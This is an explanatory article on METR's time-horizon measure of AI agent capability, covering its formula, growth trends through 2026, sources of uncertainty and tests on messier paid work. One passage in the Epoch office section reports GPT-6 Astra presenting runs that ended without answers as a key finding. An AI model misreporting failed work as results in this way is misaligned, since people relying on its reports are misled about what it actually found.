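Here *t* is the time a person needs for the task, and *h* and β are numbers that METR estimates separately for each agent. If *t* equals *h*, the exponent is zero and the probability is one half, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. β determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Because the formula uses logarithms, an agent's odds of success depend only on the ratio of *t* to *h*, so going from two minutes to four changes the odds by the same factor as going from four hours to eight.

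Odds of 4 to 1 mean four successes for every failure, or an 80% success rate. Statisticians call the natural logarithm of the odds the "log-odds" and measure it in logits. Even odds are 0 logits and odds of 4 to 1 are about 1.39. In this version of the formula, β is the number of logits an agent loses each time the task doubles in length. The 80% horizon is the task length at which the same curve crosses 80%, which is 1.39/β doublings below *h*.

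A computer searches for the values of *h* and β that best fit the passes and failures. It gives less weight to tasks from the same family, meaning tasks that resemble each other, such as making a 3×3 crossword and a 5×5 one. Each task's weight is one divided by the square root of its family's size, so a family of 16 tasks counts as much as four unrelated tasks.

### Worked example: Claude Opus 4.5

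In December 2025, METR estimated that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes, as reported in The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. Those two numbers are enough to reconstruct the whole curve:

1. The 50% horizon is 289 minutes, which is 10.7 times 27 minutes, or 3.42 doublings.
2. Over those 3.42 doublings the log-odds fall from 1.39 to 0. The slope β is therefore 1.39/3.42, or about 0.41 logits per doubling. In other words, doubling the length of a task cuts the odds of success by a third.
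3. A one-hour task is 2.27 doublings shorter than the 50% horizon. That gives log-odds of 0.92, odds of about 2.5 to 1, and a success rate of 71%.
4. A sixteen-hour task is 1.73 doublings longer than the 50% horizon. The log-odds are −0.70, so the success rate is 33%.

The same calculation works for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the 2025 paper, which had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 15. These are the success rates the two curves predict:

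| Time a person needs | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 98% | 96% |
| 15 minutes | 80% | 85% |
| 1 hour | 50% | 71% |
| 4 hours 49 minutes | 17% | 50% |
| 16 hours | 6% | 33% |

From the older model to Opus 4.5, the 50% horizon grew almost fivefold, while the 80% horizon less than doubled. Opus 4.5 could do many long tasks that the older model couldn't, but it was only slightly more reliable on fifteen-minute tasks.

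The top row looks suspicious because it shows the newer model doing worse on one-minute tasks. The curve has only two adjustable numbers, so good results on long tasks can flatten it and lower its predictions for short ones. A few failures on trivial tasks also flatten it. As Kwa points out, this means the 80% horizon isn't a fully independent measurement.

METR has since used the larger suite to revise its 50% horizon for Opus 4.5 to 320 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from just under three hours to about twelve. In March 2026 it also corrected a fitting error that had made every curve slightly too shallow and the 80% horizons generally too low. The 27-minute figure was therefore probably too low, and the true curve is probably somewhat steeper than the one in the table.

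### Common misreadings

A time horizon measures the length of tasks by how long they take people, and the most common mistake is to treat it as the agent's runtime. An agent with a five-hour horizon may never run for five hours. METR finds that when agents succeed, they are usually several times faster than people, partly because they look up fewer things and often write a piece of code in one go.

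A large amount of work isn't necessarily a long task. METR's example is a set of 1,000 maths problems that take an hour each. Solving them all is a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because 1,000 people could each solve one without speaking to each other. The same goes for searching ten million words for a few facts. In a long task, such as debugging a complex system, the later steps depend on the earlier ones. An agent that could reliably do one-hour jobs might therefore save an employer 1,000 hours, about six months of one person's working time, without being able to do a single task that takes a person a full day.

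A 50% horizon describes a model's average success rate on tasks of that length, and its success rate on any one of them can be much higher or lower. GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, succeeded every time on around a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across 26 models. In 83% of model-task pairs, all the runs ended the same way, compared with the 60% or so they would expect if each run were an independent draw from METR's curve.

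For this reason, retrying helps less than you might expect from a 50% success rate. If each attempt were an independent coin toss, three attempts would produce at least one success on 88% of tasks. If GPT-5 instead has even odds on the mixed third and always gets the same result on each of the others, three attempts would solve only about 63%, and no number of attempts would solve more than two thirds. But someone who learns which tasks fall into the reliable third can do far better than 50% by delegating only those.

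A time horizon also depends on the kind of work. METR's tasks are mostly software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Kwa writes that when METR applied the method to other work, horizons were fairly similar for mathematics but 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer visually, partly because models had trouble interpreting what was on the screen. He put Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes. Agents have become much better at using a screen since then, but there is no reason to assume that a horizon measured on software applies to law or accounting.

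Even within software, the time a task takes a human doesn't always predict whether a model will succeed. OpenAI's SWE-Lancer benchmark uses freelance programming jobs with real prices, which should be higher for jobs that take longer. But OpenAI found no correlation between a job's price and a model's success rate, and Kwa wrote that he still didn't know why.

Finally, the people METR times are newcomers to the task. An employee who has worked on a program for years knows where to look for a bug and which fixes have already failed. Kwa and colleagues found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to resolve five issues in METR's own code as the staff who maintained it. If that ratio held generally, the 4 hours 49 minutes for Opus 4.5 would correspond to 16 to 58 minutes for an experienced maintainer. Five issues are too few to establish a general ratio, but the gap is large enough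 that "five hours of work" is misleading. METR suggests thinking of it as the time a new hire or freelancer would need.

An agent with an eight-hour horizon can't necessarily replace someone who works an eight-hour day. Most jobs involve other people and results that a program can't score, and agents do worse on such work than on METR's tidier tasks.

### Why METR doesn't report a 99% horizon

Many employers would care more about a 99% horizon than a 50% one, but METR doesn't have enough tasks to measure it. Suppose an agent fails 1% of the time on tasks of a certain length. On 20 such tasks, it has an 82% chance of a perfect score, so its results would usually match those of an agent that never fails. With 300 tasks, that chance falls to about 5%. Kwa estimates that METR would need around 300 tasks in each range of lengths, but the whole January 2026 suite had 228. The 300 would also have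 to be highly diverse, or they might leave out the kind of task that the agent fails in real use.

The tasks would also need to be nearly flawless. If 2% of them had broken scoring programs or impossible instructions, even a perfect agent would score 98%. METR would then have to report a 99% horizon of zero for every model. A few broken tasks affect the 50% horizon much less.

Extending the curve to 99% doesn't give a believable measurement, because that end of the curve depends heavily on a few odd failures and on the assumption that success follows a logistic function. For Opus 4.5, the numbers in the worked example give a 99% horizon of about seven seconds. METR expects the true horizons at high reliability to grow at a similar rate to the 50% and 80% horizons. That would help someone forecast progress, but it wouldn't help a manager decide which tasks are safe to hand over today.

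How reliable an agent needs to be depends mostly on how long it takes to check its work. Suppose a job would take an employee one hour, and the agent's price and the time spent writing instructions are negligible. If the employee can check the result in ten minutes and redo the job when it is wrong, delegating saves time on average as long as the agent succeeds more than one time in six. If checking takes 50 minutes, the agent has to succeed more than five times in six, or 83%. Opus 4.5 would fall short, since the curve above puts its success rate on one-hour tasks at 71%.

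Now suppose that nobody checks, and that each mistake eventually takes 100 hours to fix. Delegating the one-hour job then saves time only if the agent fails less than 1% of the time. Kwa similarly says that tasks where reliability is critical and the results are hard to verify need a success rate of 98% or more to be worth automating. A 50% horizon of five hours, or even fifty, isn't enough to decide whether to delegate such a task. The employer would have to test the agent on many examples of that job.

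## How fast time horizons have grown, and how firm the estimate is

In 2019, OpenAI's GPT-2 had a 50% time horizon of about two seconds. By autumn 2026, the best models could finish tasks that take a person about a working week. No plausible measurement error could account for growth that large, but errors greatly affect two often-quoted numbers, the latest model's horizon and the time horizons take to double.

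Most of this series comes from *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026), as it stood in April 2026. The figures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5 come from METR.

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 2 seconds |
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour |
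| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |

The time horizon doubled about 14 times in the seven years from GPT-2 to Opus 4.6, or once every six months on average. The last four doublings, from o1 to Opus 4.6, took only 14 months.

The series has gaps, because METR can't test every model. In May 2026, for example, METR had no estimates for Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5, and it warns against treating its list as a complete record of the most capable models. The trend also rests on few points, because METR fits it only to models that set a record when they came out, and its January 2026 suite had 11 of those.

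### Seven months, four months or three

When Kwa and colleagues introduced the measure in March 2025, they found that the best 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019 and that the 80% horizon had grown at almost the same rate. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) gives the doubling times as 212 days for the 50% horizon and 213 days for the 80% horizon. This match is weaker confirmation than it looks, because METR calculates both horizons from the same curve.

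In January 2026 METR recalculated the trend on its larger suite, called Time Horizon 1.1. METR reports these doubling times for the old and new suites:

| Models included | Original suite | Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

METR didn't retest GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, so the top row uses their old estimates in both columns.

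On either suite, the doubling time is shorter if the calculation starts later, because horizons grew faster after 2023 than before, at least on these tasks. Someone who quotes "seven months" and someone who quotes "four months" may therefore be using the same measurements with different starting dates. In a year, a horizon that doubles every seven months grows a little over threefold, one that doubles every 131 days grows sevenfold, and one that doubles every 89 days grows seventeenfold.

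The estimate also depends on the choice of tasks. On the new suite, the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while those for GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 rose by 55% and 11%. Lower early estimates and higher late ones make the trend steeper, which is why the doubling time since 2023 dropped by a fifth. METR had no strict rule for choosing the added tasks, and thinks they came from a slightly different range of difficulty as a result. The new doubling time falls inside the old one's confidence interval of 129 to 211 days, but this isn't very reassuring, because the interval allows for a completely fresh set of tasks and most of the tasks were the same.

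METR also changed the software it uses to run the tests. On the original tasks, the switch raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon from 122 minutes to 164 and lowered that of OpenAI's o3 from 94 to 78. On the new suite, it made almost no difference for the three models METR tested with both programs, so most of the change in the trend probably comes from the new tasks.

A model's estimated time horizon can change considerably even when the model stays the same, as GPT-5's did. METR first estimated it at 2 hours 17 minutes, then at 3 hours 34 minutes on the new suite. By April 2026, after METR had fixed an error in its curve fitting, Lee was reporting about three hours.

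Using a doubling time also means assuming that growth is exponential. METR chose an exponential because it fitted the 2019–2025 data much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which would reach infinity on a particular date. In *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, Moss (2026) fitted four growth curves to the newer Time Horizon 1.1 results. The curves matched past growth about equally well but gave very different forecasts. A doubling time therefore summarizes past growth well but is a much weaker guide to future growth.

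### Claude Opus 4.6 and the end of the old suite

METR first put the horizon of Opus 4.6 at about 14.5 hours. In March 2026 it lowered the figure to about 12 hours, though the model's test results hadn't changed. A mistake in the regularization, a penalty that keeps a fitted curve from taking extreme shapes, had made the curves too shallow. METR says the correction reduced the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%, and those of earlier models by less.

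The estimates for strong models moved more because these models pass most of the tasks, so their success rate falls to 50% only near or beyond the length of the longest tasks in the suite. Suppose a model succeeds on 73% of four-hour tasks, which is a log-odds of 1. If its log-odds fall by 0.5 each time the task length doubles, its success rate reaches 50% after two doublings, at 16 hours. If they fall by 0.6, it reaches 50% at about 13 hours. An older model has many successes and failures on both sides of its 50% point, so changing the curve's slope hardly moves that point.

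The correction was small compared with the remaining uncertainty. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. Cotra, who works at METR, doesn't take the 12-hour estimate literally. The suite has few very long tasks, and the times humans need for them are more often guesses. METR's David Rein called the measurement "extremely noisy", and his colleague Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have changed the original estimate of 14.5 hours to something like 8 or 20.

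A time horizon can keep rising after the tasks become too easy, unlike an ordinary benchmark score, because its formula has no maximum. To show that a model has a 50% horizon of 20 hours, METR needs many tasks of about that length, and the model has to fail about half of them. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the later version of the paper by Kwa and colleagues, says such tasks are hard to build, partly because realistic ones often need a person to grade them. The January suite has few long tasks, so when a model solves most of them, almost no failures remain to limit the estimate of its horizon.

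METR reached that limit in May 2026, when it added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview with a time horizon of about 17 hours. The same day, it posted a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable on that suite. Mythos Preview may well have been better than Opus 4.6, but a five-hour gap between two such uncertain estimates is poor evidence of how much better.

Uncertainty about the latest model also makes it harder to tell how fast horizons are growing. Using the 12-hour figure for Opus 4.6, the horizon doubled every 3.4 months between o1 and Opus 4.6. The doubling time would be 4.7 months if the true figure were 5.3 hours, and 2.1 months if it were 66 hours. METR's trend line uses more models, so it is steadier than this two-model comparison, but the newest models have the most influence on its slope because they are at the end of the line. Lee concluded in April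 that nobody could say whether the acceleration of the previous few months was real or a statistical artefact.

### The longer tasks of November 2026

Adding longer tasks would help, but timing people on them is expensive. METR pays at least $50 an hour, so Lee estimates that one attempt at a 160-hour task would cost $8,000 or more. About four people usually try each task, which would bring the total to $32,000. METR would also have to find skilled programmers who could spend a month on a task, and many of them would have to quit their jobs.

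METR published its next results on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The new suite, TH2, added tasks that would take people far longer than any in the old one. Across both suites, the best time horizon doubled about every 3.6 months. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing the news site The Information, reports that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models could finish tasks that take a person about a working week. METR also tested models on tasks that call for judgement, where the models did much worse, according to Newsroom America.

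A doubling time of 3.6 months is about 110 days, between the January estimates for models since 2023 (131 days) and since 2024 (89 days). The new figure suggests that the faster pace of 2024 and 2025 continued, but it isn't evidence that growth sped up again in 2026.

The new horizons also fit the old ones fairly well. Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours in February. If horizons doubled every 3.6 months, they would have reached about 46 hours when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra seven months later. If they doubled every seven months, they would have reached 24. GPT-6 Astra's horizon of a working week is much closer to 46. Some of this agreement could be luck, since the interval around the Opus 4.6 estimate is huge, but it makes it less likely that the February result was a fluke caused by a saturated test suite.

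The main weakness of the new estimates is probably the figures for how long the tasks take people. METR had timed people on few of the longest January tasks, and Newsroom America describes the lengths of the added tasks as estimates too. If those estimates were all four times the true values, a model with a measured horizon of 40 hours would really have a horizon of 10 hours, a serious error for anyone deciding what to delegate. For someone tracking the trend, week-long horizons would arrive about seven months later than they seemed to.

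### What happens if the human times are wrong

METR calculates its trend as if the time a person needs for each task were known exactly. ErnestScribbler reran the analysis in November 2026 with the uncertainty in those times included, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The horizons were much less stable. Their confidence intervals widened by 14%, and a systematic error in the task times as large as the typical difference between one person and another would multiply or divide the horizons by 2.3.

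The doubling time is steadier because it depends only on the ratios between horizons. If METR's participants were all half as fast as they should have been, every task would look twice as long and every horizon would double. GPT-4's horizon would go from 4 minutes to 8 and Opus 4.6's from 12 hours to 24, but Opus 4.6's would still be 180 times GPT-4's.

An error that grows with the length of the task wouldn't cancel in this way. ErnestScribbler suggests that stronger people may have attempted the harder tasks, though he couldn't test this without more data from METR. Their times would then be too short for a typical professional, and METR would be underestimating the newest models in particular. The effect on the trend might still be modest. If METR timed ten-minute tasks correctly, but its ten-hour tasks would take a typical professional fifteen hours, then measured growth from ten minutes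 to ten hours would really be growth from ten minutes to fifteen hours. That is 6.5 doublings instead of 5.9, so the doubling time would be only 9% shorter.

This reanalysis used METR's tasks, so it can't show whether other tasks would give the same trend. Replacing some of the tasks in January changed the doubling time since 2023 by a fifth, more than any of ErnestScribbler's adjustments to the human times did. METR's choice of tasks is therefore probably a bigger source of uncertainty in the estimate than the accuracy of its timings.

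### Between two minutes and thirty

METR's curve assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. That is roughly true across the whole range. *BRIDGE* (2026) estimated how difficult each of METR's tasks was based on which models solved it, and found that the logarithm of human time explained 81% of the variation in difficulty. Its fitted line can also convert a task's difficulty into an estimate of how long a person would need, even if nobody has timed the task. For tasks longer than any in METR's suite, this would assume that the line stays straight.

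Nguyen and Fithian looked for bends in the relationship between a task's difficulty for AIs and the time it takes humans. Their model gives each task a difficulty and each AI an ability, and the AI's chance of success depends on the gap between the two. A task that nearly every AI fails, for instance, gets a high difficulty. They then fitted a flexible curve relating difficulty to human time on the January suite.

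The curve was close to a straight line for most lengths, but almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes. In that range, the time a task takes people is a poor predictor of how hard it is for an AI. So going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

Nguyen and Fithian checked that they weren't just fitting noise by repeatedly setting aside a fifth of the task families and predicting the results on those from the rest. Their curve did better than a straight line on all 12 scores they used. Most of the improvement came from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, mainly from the GPT-4 era, and some of the new estimates fell outside METR's original confidence intervals. The old and new curves nearly coincide for the strongest models.

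The flat stretch has little effect on the overall trend. When Nguyen and Fithian plotted the AIs' estimated abilities without using human task times, and rescaled them to match METR's chart, they got almost the same picture (an R² of 0.996). They suggest that METR may have been measuring ability and expressing it in minutes. They don't dispute the exponential growth, which appears even though the horizon estimates don't use release dates. But a statement like "GPT-4 has a horizon of four minutes" is less certain than it sounds, and there could be another flat or steep stretch among tasks that take people weeks. A large jump in the horizon there might reflect a small improvement in the model, or the reverse.

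### The Epoch Capabilities Index

If AI progress sped up in 2024, the change should also show up in measures that don't depend on how long tasks take people. The best known is Epoch AI's Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks into a single scale. *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) explains that no single benchmark can track progress for long, because a bad model and an extremely bad one both score 0% on a hard test.

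The ECI links benchmarks through models that have been tested on more than one of them. It gives each model a capability, and each benchmark a difficulty and a number for how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. On a benchmark of average sharpness, a model one unit below scores about 27%, and one two units above scores about 88%. A computer then looks for the capabilities and difficulties that best match all the scores at once. An old model and a new one can share a scale even if they were never tested on the same benchmark, as long as other models connect them.

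The best ECI score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, according to a September 2026 data insight from Epoch AI. GPT-6 Astra held the record at 169 until November, when Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174, ahead of the trend. Epoch also looked for changes of pace in four measures of capability, including the ECI, and found a clear acceleration in several of them around the time the first reasoning models appeared in 2024. Reasoning models, such as o1, work through a problem in writing before they answer.

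This supports the bend in METR's data, though the two measures cover many of the same models and both lean towards programming, mathematics and other work that a computer can check. Reinforcement learning works best on those tasks, and Epoch cautions that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose results are harder to check.

The ECI rises in a roughly straight line while time horizons curve steeply upwards. These trends are compatible because METR's formula relates a model's strength to the logarithm of its time horizon, so steady gains in strength repeatedly double the horizon. If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months and the ECI gains 14 points a year, each doubling corresponds to about four ECI points.

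This relationship can give estimates of horizons that METR hasn't measured, but one such estimate looks too long. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) reports a converted 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for the best models at the start of September 2026. If the 50% horizon of those models is a working week, it is only about one and a half times that figure. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the 50% horizon was four times the 80% horizon, and the same ratio would put the newer models' 80% horizon nearer ten hours. Naam raises a separate problem, that such figures are far above what companies see in their internal work.

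### Does a doubling mean the same thing each time?

A more basic objection applies to every measure in this section. To say that AI progress is speeding up, you need a scale on which equal steps represent equal improvements. The Celsius scale does this for temperature, since going from 10°C to 20°C is the same increase as from 20°C to 30°C, but nobody has shown that AI capability can be measured on such a scale. A student who gets six answers right out of ten is probably better at maths than one who gets four, but she isn't 50% better.

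Hours of human work are real units, which makes time horizons look safer, but they don't directly measure AI progress. Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about five hours, and Opus 4.6, released about ten weeks later, had one of about twelve. That improvement was larger than all the progress from GPT-2 to Opus 4.5 if measured in hours, but less than a tenth of the progress since GPT-2 if measured in doublings. Doublings seem more sensible, but nothing in the data requires using them, and Nguyen and Fithian found that one doubling wasn't always as hard as another.

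The ECI has a similar problem, because the size of its steps depends on the assumed curve that turns capability into a score. Under that curve, going from 27% to 50% counts as one unit and going from 50% to 88% counts as two. A differently shaped curve could fit the scores about as well and give different step sizes. Benchmark designers also aim for problems that current models can almost solve, so the tests change along with the models. If the tests of 2024 happened to suit reasoning models, both the ECI and the time horizon could show a misleading acceleration.

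The objection rules out statements such as "this model is twice as capable as the last one" and weakens the claim that AI in general is accelerating. It mostly doesn't affect the ranking of models, since a model that does better on nearly every task is probably better, whatever scale is used. It also doesn't affect claims about particular kinds of work. In early 2025, the best agent METR had tested could do about half of its one-hour tasks. A year later, the best one could do about half of those lasting somewhere between five hours and a few days. An employer with similar tasks can use that comparison without knowing how much more capable the newer agent is.

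## Open-ended and paid work

METR's week-long time horizons apply to tasks with a clear end, where a program can usually check whether the agent succeeded. Much paid work can't be checked by a program, and the person who commissions it may not know what she wants until she sees a draft. Agents do clearly worse on this open-ended work than on coding benchmarks, but it is much less clear that they are also improving more slowly at it.

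### What makes work messy

Suppose a company asks an employee to find out why customers are cancelling their subscriptions, and to do something about it. Writing a program that lists the cancellations is a well-specified task. The rest of the job is messy, for reasons that apply to a lot of office work:

- unclear goals: nobody has said whether losing ten small customers is worse than losing one large one
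- slow feedback: if she rewrites the renewal email, it will be months before she knows whether it helped
- tacit context: everyone in the office knows that last year's discount attracted people who never meant to stay, but nobody wrote it down
- other people: the sales team may resist a change, and a competitor may respond to it

She uses judgement to fill these gaps. She has to decide what a good result would look like, which evidence to trust and when to stop looking.

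METR's original paper on time horizons lists five ways in which its tasks are simpler than real ones. A program scores METR's tasks, no other agents are involved, resources are rarely scarce, a single mistake rarely causes failure, and nothing changes unless the agent changes it. METR also rated its longer tasks on 16 "messiness factors" of this sort. The average task had about three of the 16 and none had more than eight, while METR thought writing a good research paper would have between nine and 15.

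### The case against the METR graph

In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin argues that METR's results show "almost nothing" about whether AI will soon replace large numbers of knowledge workers, and that METR chose the wrong headline result. In the original paper, no model succeeded more than 30% of the time on the messier half of the tasks. METR agrees that messier tasks are more like real work, so Witkin thinks there is a strong case for treating performance on them as the main result.

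Witkin adds that models may have seen some of the answers. About 34% of the tasks in HCAST, the collection that supplied most of METR's longer tasks, have public solutions. Witkin identified 35 of the 46 HCAST task families that METR used. Of those, 11 had public solutions, and another 10 had public tasks but no public solutions. A model that has memorized the answer to an hour-long task gets credit for an hour of work, but may fail a new task of the same difficulty.

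METR gave Witkin no comment before he published, but it has addressed the realism problem elsewhere. It largely agrees with him about the level of performance, saying that its tasks are much "cleaner" than economically valuable work and that agents did worse on the messier ones. They disagree about the trend. In the original paper, success on the messier half of the tasks rose at a similar pace to success on the tidier half, with no sign of a plateau. If that pattern holds for real work, agents will reach a given success rate later on messy tasks than on tidy ones, but they will still reach it.

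Witkin's 30% is weaker evidence than it looks. The best model in that comparison, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a horizon of only an hour, and if the messier tasks were also longer, some of the failures were due to length. But METR's answer is also incomplete. Even its messier tasks are tidy by office standards, so a steady trend across them can't show what happens on a job with 12 of the 16 factors. A commenter on *the length of horizons*, a post on the forum LessWrong, was glad that METR had run extra experiments on realism but didn't think they resolved the concern about how far the trend applies.

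One reader of Witkin's essay replied that the graph clearly contains some signal, and suggested that critics write down how far they expect it to generalise and then check. That seems right, and there is now some evidence to check against.

### Passing the tests and finishing the job

The most direct way to measure the gap is to score the same work twice, once with automatic tests and once by whether someone would accept it. METR did this in *Algorithmic vs. Holistic Evaluation* (August 2025), using Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 18 real tasks from open-source software projects. The agent's code passed the projects' own tests 38% of the time. METR then reviewed the code as a maintainer would and found that none of it was ready to add to the project. The central function often worked, but the agent had left out tests or documentation, or had written code that would be hard to maintain.

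This study was small and tested an old model. An agent that produced acceptable code 15% of the time would fail all 18 tasks about one time in 20, so the true rate may have been above zero. The drop from 38% is still large, and it happened in software, the field where automatic tests work best.

The rejected code still had some value. METR estimated that someone would need 20 to 30 minutes to bring a passing attempt up to standard, about a third of the time an experienced developer would need to do the whole task. Such an agent could save time for a company that reviews all its code anyway, but a company that merged the code unread would gradually accumulate software that nobody could maintain.

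Developers can automate some of these extra checks. For example, a program can check whether documentation exists, but less easily whether it would help a new colleague. As models learn to pass the automatic checks, more of the remaining failures will be ones that only a person notices.

### METR's judgement tasks

In their November 2026 update, Kinniment and colleagues included tasks that depend heavily on judgement. One asked models to design new AI evaluations, which METR's staff then scored. This is demanding because a good evaluation has to measure something METR doesn't already know, be at a difficulty that separates current models, and have no loophole that lets a model cheat. The scorers would also use the evaluations themselves, so they had less need to guess what a customer would want.

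According to Newsroom America, METR's employees didn't consider any of the AI-designed evaluations useful. Faisal also reports that none was good enough for METR to use, but he quotes METR's rating of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar". A year earlier, every model had been "clearly below the bar". The newer rating is hard to reconcile with the finding that no design was useful, unless the bar for the rating was lower than the bar for running an evaluation.

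In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. This result is harder to interpret because philosophers disagree about which arguments are good. If the reference scores come from people, a model can lose marks for differing from them in taste as well as for reasoning badly. When judging evaluation designs, METR's staff could also undervalue an unfamiliar idea, but they can run the evaluation and see whether they learn anything from it.

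With so few of these tasks, it is hard to predict how fast models will improve on them. Matt Putz, who co-wrote the update, said that work of this kind is "much harder to study, and especially to quantify". Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, welcomed the more creative tests and wasn't surprised that models fell short, but he thought a fuller picture would need much more work.

METR (2026) had seen a similar weakness in June, when it tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 before its release. The model solved some software tasks that no public model in METR's earlier tests had managed. Even with 38 of its hardest tasks, METR couldn't find an upper limit to the model's abilities. But on a more open-ended research task, Mythos 5 poorly judged which measures of success to focus on and which information mattered most. It also occasionally misread nuanced instructions on the difficult software tasks.

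### Agents at Epoch's office

Epoch AI tested agents on its own work. In the October round, six models attempted 11 realistic tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). The tasks required models to gather context and use tools, as an employee would. Epoch scored each result against a rubric listing what it would expect from a human employee. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could safely automate the task.

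The leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%, but Hong and colleagues warn that this does not mean they are 65% of the way to automation, because they may have met the easier requirements and missed the hard ones. For example, the models proposed promising research directions but had trouble turning them into experiments that someone could run. Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of this work if a person had submitted it.

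GPT-6 Astra was running a pilot experiment on other AI models and set their token budget too low, so 22% of the runs ended without an answer. The mistake was ordinary and easy to fix, but Astra presented the missing answers as a key finding about what the models could do. A program that checked whether the experiment had run and the report was complete could have passed this work. To catch the error, someone had to question whether the result was plausible.

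Another failure was a matter of taste. Epoch gave Fable 5.1 many examples of its graphic style and asked for a new design. Fable produced a graph cluttered with far too much information, while an Epoch designer given the same job made a clean, simple chart. Fable had to infer the house style from the examples because nobody had written it down as a rule. In general, the models did better at coding and data analysis than at picking up patterns from examples or using judgement.

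The six models that Hong tested in November also fell short of the standard for employees at Epoch, a small research organisation, even though they included the two at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

Epoch's choice of tasks makes its test somewhat pessimistic, however. Epoch removed one task, making basic charts, because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart at the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work. If testers drop the tasks that models can do, the models will always seem to be failing, however much of the office's work they have taken over. When Anson Ho, a senior researcher at Epoch, tried earlier to automate his own job, AI failed every task. He predicted that this would no longer be true by the end of the decade. Being able to make basic charts is modest progress, but it came well before then.

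### Freelance projects

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika and colleagues, 2025) introduced a broader test of the same name, made from work that clients had paid for. The test has 240 projects from freelancers in 23 fields, including architecture, product design, video animation, game development and data analysis. Each project comes with the client's brief, the files needed to do the work, and the finished product that the freelancer delivered. The median project took the freelancer 11.5 hours and cost $200.

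An agent receives the brief and the files and has to produce the finished work. Human reviewers, rather than an automatic test, decide whether a reasonable client would accept its version as at least as good as the freelancer's. The main score, the automation rate, is the share of projects that pass, with no partial credit for a project that is mostly right.

When the index appeared in October 2025, the best agent passed 2.5% of the projects, meaning its work matched the freelancer's, and GPT-5 passed 1.7%. About 46% of the failures involved work below a professional standard, and 36% involved incomplete or malformed deliverables. Anthropic's November 2026 announcement of Claude Fable 5.2 reports a pass rate of 41.3% for the new model and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

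Whole-project scoring helps to explain both the low start and the sudden rise. Imagine that every project has 20 requirements, that an agent meets each with the same probability, and that one miss loses the job:

| Chance of meeting each requirement | Chance of meeting all 20 |
|---|---|
| 83% | 2% |
| 90% | 12% |
| 96% | 44% |
| 99% | 82% |

An agent could go from completing 2% of projects to completing 44% by improving from 83% to 96% on the individual requirements. Real requirements aren't independent or equally hard, but the example shows why a client might notice little change for a long time and then a lot within a few months. It also shows how Epoch's models could meet 65% of a rubric without finishing any job properly.

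The pass rate on the freelance projects is still well below what METR's results would suggest. GPT-6 Astra has a time horizon of about 40 hours, a working week. If its success rate falls with task length as steeply as Claude Opus 4.5's does, it would succeed on about two thirds of METR's 11.5-hour tasks, but it passed about a fifth of the freelance projects. The comparison is rough because the projects vary in length and the freelancers were specialists, while METR times newcomers. But differences in timing alone are unlikely to explain such a large gap.

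The index measures more than judgement. An agent may understand what a client wants from an animation and still fail because it can't see that two objects overlap in the finished video. Mazeika and colleagues also excluded jobs that require talking to the client or working in a team, so the index leaves out some of the messiest parts of freelance work, such as asking what the brief means or persuading someone that one design is better than another. A score of 41.3% therefore doesn't mean that an agent could take over 41.3% of freelancers' jobs or working hours.

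This may partly explain why Epoch's results look so much worse. Epoch's staff judge the work by habits and standards they have built up together, while a freelancer's client has at least tried to put everything into the brief. With only 11 tasks, chance could also play a part. A model with a 21% chance of passing each task would fail all 11 about 7% of the time.

### Lower, but not clearly slower

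Agents do worse on all of these tests than on tidy benchmarks, although the tests cover different work and had different judges. That is good evidence for the first half of Witkin's objection. An employer can't conclude from a 40-hour horizon that an agent will do a good week's work in a design studio or a research group.
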